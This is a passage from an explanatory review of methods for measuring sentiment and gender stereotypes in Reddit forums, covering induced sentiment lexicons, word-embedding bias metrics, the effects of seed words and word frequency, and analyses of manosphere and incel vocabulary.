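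| r/femalefashionadvice | gorgeous, adore, lovely, stunning, thursdays, mondays, tuesdays, killer, loooove, fabulous | gross, marks, blood, rough, painful, worse, messed, causing, horribly, poor |
| r/malefashionadvice | sweet, beautiful, cool, those, vouch, plus, dig, perfect, makes, interesting | gross, annoying, dirty, stupid, armpits, shitty, crap, garbage, crappy, sweaty |
| r/mensrights | wonderful, favorite, excellent, watch, enjoyed, honey, clip, enjoying, fan, episode | vile, evil, disgusting, horribly, cruel, hating, misogynistic, hateful, sexist, bigots |

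("D" is usually what remains of the smiley ":D" after the program strips punctuation, and "lt3" is what remains of a typed heart.)

Most of these words reflect what members of each forum discuss. The negative words in r/trollxchromosomes are largely medical, and in r/xxfitness they are almost all physical complaints such as "flu" and "headache". Weekdays are positive in r/femalefashionadvice because members post their outfits by day of the week, a custom that r/malefashionadvice lacks. In r/mensrights, "watch", "clip" and "episode" probably come from members recommending videos.

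A few scores do seem to reflect a community's values. "Brother" and "brothers" are more positive in r/mensrights than in the other eight forums, which Lucy and Mendelsohn take as a sign that members value solidarity among men. The fifteen most negative words in r/mensrights include "misandrist" and "manhating". "Troll" and "trolls" are negative in most forums but very positive in r/trollxchromosomes, whose members use them as a friendly name for themselves.

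The table also shows the method's errors. "Those", "plus" and "makes" are among the most positive words in r/malefashionadvice, although they do not express praise. "Dealing" and "minor" probably score as negative in r/trollxchromosomes because they occur in posts about infections. None of the forty words from the two women's forums describes what women are like. The extremes of these lists contain few stereotypes, since most of the words either express general praise or complaint or are specific to the forum's subject.

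### Which forums resemble each other

To compare whole lists, Lucy and Mendelsohn computed the cosine similarity of the sentiment vectors for all 36 pairs of the nine forums. The average was 0.37. The table gives the five highest and five lowest values. Its last column shows whether the two forums fell into the same group when a program sorted all 400 forums into 20 groups by their text.

| Pair | Sentiment similarity | Same gender? | Same text group? |
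|---|---|---|---|
| askmen, askwomen | 0.67 | no | yes |
| askgaybros, askmen | 0.61 | yes | yes |
| askwomen, trollxchromosomes | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| actuallesbians, trollxchromosomes | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| askgaybros, askwomen | 0.53 | no | yes |
| mensrights, xxfitness | 0.22 | no | no |
| malefashionadvice, mensrights | 0.22 | yes | no |
| malefashionadvice, trollxchromosomes | 0.22 | no | no |
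| askwomen, malefashionadvice | 0.19 | no | no |
| femalefashionadvice, mensrights | 0.18 | no | no |

Text group fully separates the five most similar pairs from the five least similar, but gender does not. The five forums that make up the most similar pairs are all places for personal conversation, and each of the least similar pairs includes r/mensrights or r/malefashionadvice. The most similar pair consists of a men's forum and a women's forum. Both forums address the same gender in three of the five most similar pairs and one of the five least similar, which is a slight tendency at most, since the same is true of 16 of all 36 pairs. Lucy and Mendelsohn conclude that sentiment does not divide evenly by gender.

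Grouping the forums by their users separates them by gender more clearly than grouping them by their text. The program put all five women's forums in one user group, along with r/weddingplanning and r/makeupaddiction, but spread the four men's forums over three groups. The two fashion forums are in the same text group but in different user groups. Lucy and Mendelsohn suggest that women may gather in a few places because much of Reddit has a masculine culture that can be hostile to them.

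Across the 36 pairs, sentiment similarity had a rank correlation of 0.64 with text similarity and 0.42 with user similarity. Part of the link with users comes from the text, since forums that share users also tend to have similar text (0.43). The three published correlations imply that the correlation between sentiment and users falls to about 0.22 when text similarity is held constant, while the correlation between sentiment and text falls only to about 0.56 when user similarity is held constant.

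These correlations are less certain than they look, because the 36 pairs of forums are not independent. Each forum appears in eight pairs, so an unusual list from r/mensrights, for example, would lower eight similarities at once. If Lucy and Mendelsohn treated the pairs as separate observations, the p-values they report (p < 0.0001 for text and p = 0.01 for users) are probably too low. A better test would shuffle the forum names many times and count how often a correlation at least as strong appears by chance.

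The way they handled missing words is a bigger problem. Each list covers only 5,000 words, and they gave a score of zero to any word that was on another forum's list but not on this one. A word missing from either list then adds nothing to the cosine's numerator, but it still adds to the length of the vector that does contain it. If the scores in both lists are equally spread out, the result is roughly

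cosine ≈ share of words on both lists × correlation of the scores for those words

Suppose two pairs of forums agree equally well on the words they share, with a correlation of 0.7. If the first pair shares 90% of its words, its similarity is 0.63. If the second shares 50%, its similarity is 0.35. The second pair looks much less similar only because it shares fewer words. Forums with similar topics share more words, so the measure itself creates some of the link between sentiment and text, and may also create some of the neat pattern in the table. Hamilton and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only shared words.

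The choice of forums also mixes gender with topic. Among the nine, r/mensrights has no counterpart for women and r/xxfitness has none for men. Only the two question forums and the two fashion forums are close matches. The question forums were the most similar pair. The fashion forums are in neither half of the table, so their value is between 0.22 and 0.53, which shows that a shared topic does not guarantee similar sentiment. Two matched pairs can show that women's and men's forums are sometimes alike, but they are too few to measure how much difference gender makes in general.

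### Words that follow gender

Single words might split by gender even if whole lists do not. Lucy and Mendelsohn looked for the words whose scores varied most across the nine forums and named the two forums at each extreme. "Sounds", "hilarious" and "obsessed" were most positive in two women's forums and most negative in two men's forums. "Absolutely" varied by topic instead, and was most positive in the two fashion forums and most negative in r/askwomen and r/askmen. "Sharp" was most positive in two women's forums, r/actuallesbians and r/femalefashionadvice, and most negative in two others, r/xxfitness and r/trollxchromosomes. The word is probably positive when it describes a suit and negative when it describes pain.

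The clearest case is "omg", which was more positive in all five women's forums than in any of the four men's. Earlier research had found that women use such forms more often, and the scores show that the word is also used differently in the two groups of forums. In the women's forums it usually expresses enthusiasm, as when a member of r/femalefashionadvice admires a dress from a television show. In the men's forums, people often use it when repeating what somebody else said.

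With thousands of words to choose from, some are likely to score higher in all five women's forums than in the other four by luck. There are 126 ways to choose which five of nine forums score highest, so each word has a 1 in 126 chance of splitting this way by luck. If all nine lists shared 2,000 words, about sixteen would. "Omg" is more convincing than a word picked from the lists afterwards, because earlier research had already linked it to women and the posts suggest a plausible explanation.

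### A comparison with Twitter

Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky (2013), in *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, had found words whose sentiment differed between women and men. They collected 800,000 tweets in each of three languages (English, Spanish and Russian), half by women and half by men. For English they took the writers' gender from linked Facebook or MySpace profiles, and for the other two languages they inferred it from names. For each word they counted the tweets in which it appeared with positive terms and with negative terms, and computed the positive share for each gender:

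p(positive | gender) = positive count / (positive count + negative count)

The difference between the two shares measures how much gender affects the word. If 30 of 40 such tweets by women and 10 of 40 by men are positive, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the difference is 0.5.

"Weakness" was more often positive in women's tweets, as in admitting a weakness for chocolate, and more often negative in men's. "Overdressed" had the largest possible difference, 1.0, with men using it positively and women negatively. A complete split like this is much more likely with three or four tweets than with hundreds, and Volkova and colleagues don't state how many tweets they used for the word. Some other results look accidental, such as the Spanish word for "horrifies" being more positive for men by 0.7.

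But some of the differences were real. When Volkova and colleagues gave a program separate word scores for women and men, its accuracy in telling positive English tweets from negative ones rose from 71% to 73%. When they shuffled the male and female words at random, accuracy was 70%. There were similar small gains in Spanish and Russian.

Lucy and Mendelsohn checked whether the two English words showed the same pattern on Reddit as on Twitter. "Weakness" scored −2.06 in r/xxfitness and +0.91 in r/actuallesbians, both women's forums. In a fitness forum, the word more likely refers to a weak muscle than to a fondness for something like chocolate. "Overdressed" scored about the same in r/malefashionadvice (−0.60) and r/femalefashionadvice (−0.67), so men's positive use of the word on Twitter did not appear in the men's forum.

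This does not refute the Twitter study, because an average over all women's tweets can be positive even if women in one fitness forum use the word negatively, and the forum scores do not separate comments by the writer's gender. The scores for "overdressed" are also imprecise. In r/femalefashionadvice, the standard deviation over the 50 runs was 0.85, larger than the score itself. But the comparison shows that a word's male-female difference on one site does not reliably predict its sentiment in a particular forum.

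### Later studies

Several later studies of gendered communities use other methods to measure something close to sentiment, and some of them concern the manosphere. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (De Kock, 2024) builds a lexicon of 455 new terms from over 4 million posts and comments written in 50 manosphere subreddits between April and December 2018. The method represents users and words as vectors in the same space and scores a word by how closely it matches a group of users. The scores measure how typical a word is of a group, and a word can be typical whether members like or despise what it refers to. *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which studies Reddit communities in general, fine-tunes a language model on one community's posts and looks for the words whose vectors move most.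 This finds words with unusual meanings but, like De Kock's scores, doesn't measure valence.

*Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) is more closely related to the sentiment lists. It covers fourteen years of posts from 60 subreddits and seven other forums, mostly for men. Like SemAxis, its method draws a line between two sets of opposite words, here "lovable" and "detestable". The word vectors come from the language model BERT, so they vary with the sentence the word appears in. The researchers replaced every term for a woman with "person" or "people" before scoring it, so that the score would measure the tone of the sentence rather than the word.

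These contexts were more detestable in the manosphere than in five ordinary relationship forums, and were worst from late 2017 to mid-2019, when the "incel" (involuntary celibate) movement was at its height. The few women-led forums in the collection used a contemptuous word for men, "moids", similar to the men's "foids" for women. Both words appeared in more dehumanising contexts than plain "men" and "women" did. Lucy and colleagues warn that a score like this cannot show whether writers think women are unpleasant or are describing unpleasant things that happen to them.

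*Extracting Semantic Representations of Sexual Biases from Word Vectors* (Chen and Hsieh, 2019) uses word vectors to study language that disparages women on PTT, a large Chinese-language forum.

Other researchers have used ready-made tools to compare the tone of women's and men's posts. *Exploring Gender Differences in Chronic Pain Discussions on Reddit* (2025), for example, applied a general word list to posts by women and men about chronic pain. Using one list makes the two groups easy to compare, but it gives words such as "weakness" the same valence for everyone.

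*Feelings about Bodies* (Sanchez, Chu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating gender from topic. The study covered posts from 2019 to 2023 in 46 subreddits about diet, fitness and related mental health problems, and measured emotion with a language model trained to recognise it. Twenty-six of the forums also had a gender score, based on how much their users overlapped with those of known women's and men's forums. Posts in the more feminine forums expressed more emotion, including more sadness and disappointment. But these forums also tended to be about becoming thin, while the masculine ones were about building muscle, and the gender scale and the thinness-to-muscle scale had a correlation of 0.84. Women's forums about muscle, such as r/xxfitness, were low in negative emotion, much like the men's.

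Sanchez and colleagues also ran their tools on ten matched pairs of forums from earlier research, including r/AskMen with r/AskWomen and r/daddit (for fathers) with r/Mommit (for mothers). They found no clear pattern distinguishing the men's forums from the women's. This agrees with the 2018 study, in which r/AskMen and r/AskWomen were highly similar, and the evidence is somewhat stronger because it covers more pairs and the scores don't depend on shared vocabulary.

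A small difference in sentiment between women's and men's writing can remain when the writers' gender is known and the topic is the same. *Feminist voices, partisan networks* (2026) analyses tweets by members of the European Parliament. Overall, 50.2% of the women's tweets were positive, compared with 41.1% of the men's. In tweets about feminism, the figures were 51.8% and 45.5%, a gap of about six percentage points rather than nine.

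## When a word's score reflects a stereotype and when it does not

Suppose "emotional" has a negative score in a men's forum. This would show that members think women are too emotional only if the score correctly reflects how they use the word, they mean it as a criticism, they apply it to women more than to men, and many of them do so. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Lucy and Mendelsohn looked at posts containing some of the words whose scores varied most and usually found another explanation for the scores.

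### Other explanations for a score

They attribute much of the variation between forums to words with several senses. The nearest neighbours of "sick" include "nauseous" in r/xxfitness, "disgusting" in r/mensrights and "dope" (slang for excellent) in r/malefashionadvice. A member of r/malefashionadvice writes that a picture "looks sick" as praise, while a member of r/mensrights condemns a "sick twisted person". Looking up a word's neighbours takes a minute and usually reveals this kind of difference.

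When the topic causes a word's score, the word's neighbours are less help in telling whether the score reflects a stereotype. For example, "men" scores low in r/mensrights because of posts about injustices to men. If its neighbours there were "abuse" and "unfair", they could equally come from a forum that accuses men or one that defends them.

Some scores depend on how a forum's members talk. In r/femalefashionadvice, members congratulate each other by saying they are "so jealous", so a word for an unpleasant feeling works as a compliment. "Sounds" has almost no valence of its own, but people use it to introduce a judgement. One post in r/femalefashionadvice praises somebody's plan because it sounds polite and productive, and one in r/askgaybros tells a member that it sounds as if they have bad friends. The score of "sounds" therefore mostly depends on whether members tend to encourage or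 criticise. Women's and men's forums may differ in this, but that difference does not reflect a belief about women or men.

It also matters whether people are describing themselves or somebody else. A member of r/trollxchromosomes is happily "obsessed" with a podcast, while a member of r/mensrights complains that many female teachers are "feminist obsessed". Lucy and Mendelsohn attribute the difference in scores to people using the word warmly about their own passions and critically about other people's. This doesn't rule out a stereotype, since the second post is a complaint about a group of women. If many posts in r/mensrights called women obsessed, both explanations would be partly right, and the score could not be used to tell their effects apart.

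Sarcasm can hide a stereotype. "Ladies" has a positive score in both r/actuallesbians and r/mensrights. Members of r/actuallesbians use it as a friendly name for each other and as a word for the women they are attracted to. In r/mensrights it is usually patronising, as in a post that tells "ladies" to give up some of their "numerous privileges". Lucy and Mendelsohn call the positive score in r/mensrights a mistake by SentProp. Sarcastic writers choose polite words on purpose, so the words around "ladies" may be much the same as in a sincere greeting.

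They also note that the score had a high standard deviation, which suggested a problem. But if members were sarcastic in a consistent way, the score could be just as wrong with a small standard deviation.

Reclaimed words are insults that their targets adopt as friendly or proud names, and an induced lexicon can score them more accurately than a general one. For example, SentProp correctly scored "troll" as positive in r/trollxchromosomes. It would have more trouble with a forum where half the posts used a reclaimed insult warmly and half quoted abuse that members had received, because the word's single vector would mix the two uses.

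Finally, members of two forums can dislike the same thing for different reasons. The word "feminists" is about as negative in r/actuallesbians as in r/mensrights, and roughly neutral in r/askmen. Members of r/mensrights see feminism as an opponent. Members of r/actuallesbians object that many feminist movements exclude LGBTQ people, but they mostly do not disapprove of feminists in general. One post complains of transphobia from "some feminists". A researcher with only the two scores could not distinguish these attitudes.

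### The choice of seed words

Even if members use a word in one plain sense, the measurement may be wrong. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 papers that measure bias in text. Some sets contain the associations they are supposed to measure. One set for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". Another, for domestic work, includes "mom" and "mum", so almost any text would appear to link mothers with housework.

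To see how much the choice matters, they imagined a researcher who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word vectors on about 25 million words of reviews of romance novels and 14 million of history and biography. For each of six published sets of words for women, they averaged the vectors and computed the cosine between this average and the average for a set of unpleasant words. One of the six sets begins "woman, women, she, her", and another includes "lady", "nun" and "actress".

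The result for romance was about the same with every set of seed words, but the result for history and biography varied widely. The two genres looked alike with some sets and very different with others. The researcher's conclusion would therefore depend on which earlier paper the seed words came from.

In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared survey answers with ready-made word vectors. The choice of seeds made little difference for most of the qualities they studied, but gender was the exception. Replacing seeds such as "he" and "she" with the words printed on the survey's scale lowered the correlation with people's answers by about 0.5.

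SentProp needs seed words only for good and bad, but these can also distort scores in a particular forum. Members of r/actuallesbians write about loving women, which could move "women" and "ladies" closer to the positive seeds "love", "loved" and "loves", even in posts about heartbreak. A simple test is to run SentProp again with different seeds. Turney and Littman's fourteen seeds would suit this test because they contain no form of "love" or "hate". Hamilton and colleagues' seeds for standard English, such as "pleasant" and "unfortunate", are less suitable because they also include "love" and "loved".

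A word's frequency can also distort its score. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they measured how much closer typically Black names were to unpleasant words than typically white names were. This measure had a correlation of 0.23 with the area's average score on a psychological test of implicit racial bias, but the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for how often the Black names occurred.

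Van Loon and colleagues argue that rare words end up closer to negative words because people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. If "ladies" were much rarer than "women" in some forum, its score could be lower for this reason alone. They used word2vec, so the effect may be larger or smaller with SentProp's vectors. It is safest to compare words that are about equally common.

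### Vectors that change with the posts

A forum's posts are only a sample of what its members might have written. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) tested how much word vectors depend on that sample. They used six collections of text, including posts from r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians, and trained 50 sets of vectors with each of four methods. For each set, they randomly drew as many documents as the collection contained, putting each one back before drawing the next. On average, about 37% of the documents are missing from such a sample, and others appear more than once.

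The neighbours of many words changed from sample to sample. For "men" in r/AskHistorians, even the two nearest words could change rank, and the fourth could drop out of the top ten. In rulings from an American appeals court, the nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion" in one sample, and "incarceration" and "visit" in another. Across seven samples, no word appeared in the top ten every time. A researcher who trained only one set of vectors could have written a plausible account of the court's attitudes from any one of these lists.

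Variation was greater with less text, and greatest for vectors made from positive PMI and singular value decomposition, the general method SentProp uses. However, Antoniak and Mimno's version randomly skips some occurrences of common words, which adds variation. Hamilton and colleagues don't mention such a step, so their vectors may be steadier. Most of the gendered forums also have at least as much text as r/AskHistorians, which had about 4 million words.

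SentProp's standard deviation doesn't include this variation, because all 50 runs use the same vectors. For a fuller estimate, a researcher would draw a new sample of posts each time, rebuild the vectors and the network, and run the walks from randomly chosen seeds. Antoniak and Mimno found that about 20 samples were enough. On Reddit, it would be better to sample whole threads than single comments, since one long argument can contain a word hundreds of times.

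### The case for reading scores as shared attitudes

Despite these problems, word vectors do contain information about what people believe. Joseph and Morgan asked 247 Americans to rate 57 kinds of people, such as "boy", "nurse" and "thug", on 17 qualities, including how good, powerful and old they are. They then compared the ratings with positions computed from twelve sets of word vectors. To test a single belief, such as how old a boy is, they listed all the kinds of people whom respondents clearly considered younger or older than a boy, and counted how many the vectors placed on the correct side of "boy".

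On average, the vectors placed 74.9% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. This figure somewhat overstates their accuracy because it uses the best method for each quality. Across all methods, the average correlation with the survey was only 0.32. The vectors were almost always right about extreme beliefs, but much less reliable about neutral or disputed ones. They also reflected beliefs about gender better than beliefs about race. A very high or low score for a word that names a group is therefore fairly good evidence of a common attitude to that group. The results apply only partly to forums, because the vectors came from large general collections of text, and they provide little evidence about words such as "crazy", which do not name a group.

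*Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (Yoder, Perry and colleagues, 2023) makes a more direct argument, based on 6.2 million comments from incels.is, a large incel forum. Yoder and colleagues collected the adjectives that members used for groups such as women, and the verbs that had those groups as subject or object. The most typical adjectives for women included "old", "fat", "young" and "hot". A few such phrases might come from a few unusual members, but the researchers argue that associations repeated across millions of posts are more likely to reflect widely shared beliefs.

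That is reasonable, but a few people can write many of the posts. On the same forum, the 5% of users most central to its discussions, about 340 people, wrote roughly as many posts as everyone else combined. A word list computed from all the posts therefore gives these people about half the weight. To show that a belief is shared, a researcher should also count how many members express it.

If a word does not name a group, its negative score is reasonable evidence of a gender stereotype when the researcher can link the word to women or men, show that the score is stable, compare it with the word's score in another forum on the same topic, and confirm the interpretation by reading posts.

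### Checking "crazy"

"Crazy" is a good word to test because people often use it to dismiss women. It has a negative score in r/TwoXChromosomes and a positive one in r/sports, but Hamilton and colleagues do not report whom or what members of either forum call crazy.

A program could analyse the grammar of each sentence, as Yoder and colleagues did, and sort the uses of "crazy" by whether they describe women, men or something else. If most uses described prices, rules or the weather, there would be little reason to look for a gender stereotype. Otherwise, the counts should be compared with how often the forum mentions women and men. In an invented example, "crazy" describes women 300 times and men 300 times in a forum that mentions women 60,000 times and men 30,000 times. Members call women crazy in 0.5% of mentions and men in 1%, so the word is more strongly associated with men even though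 the counts are equal.

The next step is to recompute the score with other seeds and with about 20 samples of threads. If "crazy" is negative in nearly every run, the score is not due to the choice of seeds or to a few long arguments. This does not show whether the score results from a stereotype, because one that results from the forum's topic will be just as stable.

A comparison with r/sports cannot show why "crazy" has the score it does, because the two forums differ in both topic and intended audience. A relationship forum open to everyone would be a better match. If "crazy" is equally negative there, the topic may be enough to explain the score. If it is much less negative, something else about r/TwoXChromosomes probably matters, such as its members' experiences or beliefs.

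Researchers could also make the comparison within one forum. Before computing the vectors, the program could replace "crazy" with one invented word where it describes a woman and another where it describes a man. Each invented word would get its own score from the same seeds and community. A clearly lower score for the women's version would suggest that people use "crazy" more harshly about women. This would work only if both versions were common enough to have reliable vectors and about equally frequent.

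Someone still has to read the posts, because people quote words they object to. If a woman writes that her former boyfriend tells everyone she is crazy, the context is negative and the word describes a woman, so a program would count the post as evidence of the stereotype even though she is complaining about it. If r/TwoXChromosomes contained many such posts, "crazy" could pass every earlier test even though its score largely reflected women's objections to the stereotype rather than belief in it.

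Two people who know the forum's slang could each read 200 random posts and mark whether the writer is calling somebody crazy, quoting somebody else or joking. If 30% of the posts were quotations, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether quotation is common or rare.

### Language models and reclaimed words

A language model could classify every post instead of 200, if it can recognise quotation, sarcasm and reclaimed words. Recent tests on reclaimed slurs are discouraging, although people also find the task hard. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. One of the slurs was the "b-word", an insult for women that some women use among themselves. Members of the targeted groups marked whether each use was reclaimed, whom it targeted and whether they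 would report the post as hate speech.

The readers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement was 0.21 for the b-word and lower for the other two slurs. Interviews with seven of the readers suggested that their personal histories explained some of the disagreement. Perspective API, an older program that many websites have used to detect abusive comments, also matched the readers' judgements poorly.

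In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested newer systems on the same posts. They compared four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with four systems built for moderation. None agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and being built for moderation made little difference. All eight did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

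These results may make current models look worse than they are. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and newer models may do better. The human labels are also an uncertain standard. If three readers call a use reclaimed and two call it derogatory, a model that gives the minority label is not plainly wrong. Some of the moderation systems could only flag a post, and Chance and Chang counted every flag as a derogatory label for the slur, although something else in the post might have triggered it.

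Training a model specifically to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs is difficult too. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to do this for English, Spanish and Italian tweets. The organisers' data contained far fewer reclaimed uses than other uses, and people reclaim slurs differently in each language and culture. A model that recognises sarcasm well in English may miss it in Italian.

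A patronising use of "ladies" may be harder for a model to detect because the word, unlike a slur, is not a sign that a post needs care. Before relying on a model's labels, a researcher should compare them with the human readers' labels for the same 200 posts, separately for each forum. If the model missed sarcasm more often in r/mensrights than in r/actuallesbians, its errors would make the two forums look more alike than they are.

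## How positive are the words associated with women and men?

Many studies first find the words associated with women or men in a body of text, then look up how positive those words are in a sentiment lexicon. Every word they score therefore has some link to gender, whereas a researcher who starts with a low score for "crazy" still has to find out whether the word is linked to gender. But the results depend on how the studies measure that link and which lexicon they use.

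### Three measures of gender association

A word's gender association is how much closer it is, in text or in an embedding, to words for women than to words for men. Most of the studies below use the same eight words for women (female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter and sister) and their male counterparts for men.

The simplest measure averages the vectors of each set and compares a word's cosine similarity with the two averages:

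association(w) = cos(w, women's average) − cos(w, men's average)

Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues used this measure in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*. In the manosphere forum r/TheRedPill, "casual" scored 0.224, probably because members write so much about casual relationships with women.

The single-category word embedding association test (SC-WEAT) also takes into account how much the individual cosines vary. It derives from WEAT, a 2017 test that compares two groups of words, such as instruments and weapons, by their closeness to two other groups, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. WEAT imitates a psychological test of how quickly people pair such words. SC-WEAT puts a single word in place of the first two groups:

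d(w) = [mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / standard deviation of cos(w, x)

Here a runs over the words for women, b over the words for men, and x over all sixteen. If a word has an average cosine of 0.30 with the words for women and 0.24 with the words for men, and the sixteen cosines have a standard deviation of 0.06, then d is 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. d can't exceed 2, because the standard deviation is always at least half the gap between the two averages. d can be large even when the gap is small. For example, averages of 0.11 and 0.09 also give a d of 1 if the standard deviation is 0.02.

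The PMI difference needs no vectors. It is a word's PMI with the words for women minus its PMI with the words for men. How common the word is overall cancels out, which leaves

PMI(w, women) − PMI(w, men) = log [ p(w | women) / p(w | men) ]

where p(w | women) is the probability that a word found near one of the words for women is w. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, computed this difference for the English Wikipedia of 2014, using natural logarithms and counting words up to ten places apart. For "nurse" it was 1.316. Since e^1.316 is 3.73, a word near a word for women is 3.73 times as likely to be "nurse" as a word near a word for men.

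The raw counts may differ much less than the ratios. On Wikipedia, the eight words for men are about three times as common as the eight for women, so "nurse" could have a ratio of 3.73 while occurring only about a quarter more often near the words for women than near the words for men.

Valentini and colleagues also derive a 95% confidence interval, which works when the word makes up only a small share of all neighbours:

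difference ± 1.96 × √(1/f(women) + 1/f(men))

Here f(women) and f(men) are how many times the word occurs near each set. With invented counts of 1,260 and 1,000 for "nurse", the interval for the ratio would be 3.4 to 4.1. With counts of 13 and 10, more realistic for a small forum, it would be about 1.6 to 8.5. The formula treats occurrences as independent, but one article on nursing may use the word a hundred times, so the true interval is probably wider.

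On Wikipedia, the PMI difference and two measures based on word vectors were about equally good at predicting the share of women in American occupations, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.71. The PMI difference was better at showing which associations were statistically significant. The usual test for vectors shuffles the sixteen gender words between the two sets and counts how often this produces as large a gap. The test is weak with so few words, and only two occupations passed it, while most passed the test based on PMI.

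Vectors cope better with scarce text, but they can give a word a strong female association even if it never describes a woman.

### The effect of word frequency

In word vectors, a word's gender association often depends on how common the word is, though it should not. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) examined widely used vectors from GloVe, another program that learns embeddings. The 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned strongly towards men on average, and rarer words leaned towards women. In vectors from word2vec, the hundred most frequent words shifted sharply towards men.

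English might really use common words more often in connection with men. To test this, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words of the 2021 English Wikipedia and trained new vectors on the shuffled text. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so no real association can survive. On average across five runs, frequent words still leaned towards men, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. The PMI difference leaned slightly towards men throughout and showed no clear dependence on frequency.

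They suggest that the cause is how often the gender words occur. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in that Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times. Embeddings partly reflect word frequency, so very common words may end up closer to "he" for that reason alone.

The effect could be reversed in a forum whose members write mostly about women. In r/TheRedPill, the adjectives most closely tied to women are much more common than those tied to men. "Casual" occurs 6,773 times, while "tactician", near the top of the men's list, occurs 29 times. This may reflect what members talk about, but nobody has run the shuffling test on this forum to rule out an artefact.

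### Two forums about dating

Ferrer and colleagues trained word2vec vectors on 2.8 million comments that about 106,000 people posted in r/TheRedPill between 2012 and 2018. They first ran WEAT with standard word lists. Words for men were closer to career words and words for women were closer to family words, but they found no significant link between men and science or between women and the arts. A test that uses ready-made lists can only detect stereotypes that a researcher already has in mind.

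They therefore took the 300 adjectives most closely tied to each gender, had a program sort them into 45 groups of similar words, and used a semantic dictionary to label each group by topic. VADER, a general sentiment tool for social media, gave each word a score from −1 to +1. The table shows some of the most distinctive topics, ranked by how many groups of words they cover. A dash means no group for that gender had the label.

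| Topic | Mean sentiment | Rank for women | Rank for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy and physiology | −0.120 | 1 | 25 |
| Intimate and sexual relationships | −0.035 | 2 | 30 |
| Judgement of appearance | +0.475 | 3 | 40 |
| Power and organising | +0.087 | 61 | 1 |
| Egoism | +0.090 | – | 5 |
| Toughness | −0.004 | – | 7 |

Members describe men by inner qualities, with words such as "visionary", and women by their looks and sexual availability. Appearance is the most positive topic in the table, but it is also one of the clearest signs of a stereotype.

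Individual words are less reliable than topics. The top seven adjectives for women include "bumble", the name of a dating app, which the program wrongly tagged as an adjective. Those for men include "gurian", which occurs only 16 times and looks like a surname. When Ferrer and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten random halves of the comments, the topics' differences in rank between women and men stayed similar.

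For comparison, they analysed 1.4 million comments from r/dating_advice, whose rules forbid sexist remarks. In these comments, the most negative groups of words concern men. One group contains "irresponsible", "erratic", "unreliable" and "impulsive", and another contains "narcissistic", "misogynistic", "egotistical" and "arrogant". The leading topic for men, general judgements of good or bad, has a mean sentiment of −0.165. The leading topics for women include quantities and place names, which suggest no particular stereotype.

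Ferrer and colleagues conclude that r/dating_advice is slightly biased against men. But reporting bias could produce the same pattern if many of the people asking for advice are women with difficult boyfriends. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether members complain about particular men or about men in general.

### Slang that a general lexicon misses

VADER includes some internet slang, but it scores any word it does not list as zero. A forum's own insults, if unlisted, therefore count as neutral and pull the average towards zero. For example, if five words associated with women score +0.2 each and five unlisted insults score 0, the average is +0.1. If VADER listed the insults at −0.8 each, the average would be −0.3.

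In *The incel lexicon*, Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues (2021) compared about 3.6 million comments from three incel subreddits with 2.1 million random Reddit comments. They ranked the words in each collection by frequency to find those whose ranks differed most.

| Word | Rank in incel comments | Rank in random comments |
|---|---|---|
| women | 27 | 516 |
| chad (a sexually successful man) | 85 | 4,876 |
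| ugly | 117 | 2,125 |
| foids (an insult for women) | 329 | 40,759 |
| roastie (an insult for women) | 721 | 113,439 |

Their final list has 22 terms, and about two thirds are slang. Five are insults for women that a general lexicon is unlikely to include, and such a lexicon could include "Chad" only as a name or a country. An induced lexicon would cover these terms better, since all 22 are among the 900 most common words in the incel comments and SentProp scores up to 5,000 words.

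Even correct word scores can misrepresent how forum members view women and men. "Ugly" is negative, but in these forums the words around it refer mostly to men. Members often call themselves ugly, so the word's low score partly reflects self-contempt. "All women" is the phrase that most distinguishes the incels' use of "women" from other Reddit users'. People use "all" to generalise about a group, but the word has almost no valence, so its score does not capture the generalisation.

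### Words that describe women and men

Closeness to "she" is only an indirect sign that a word describes a woman. Two studies used grammar to find the words people apply to women and men.

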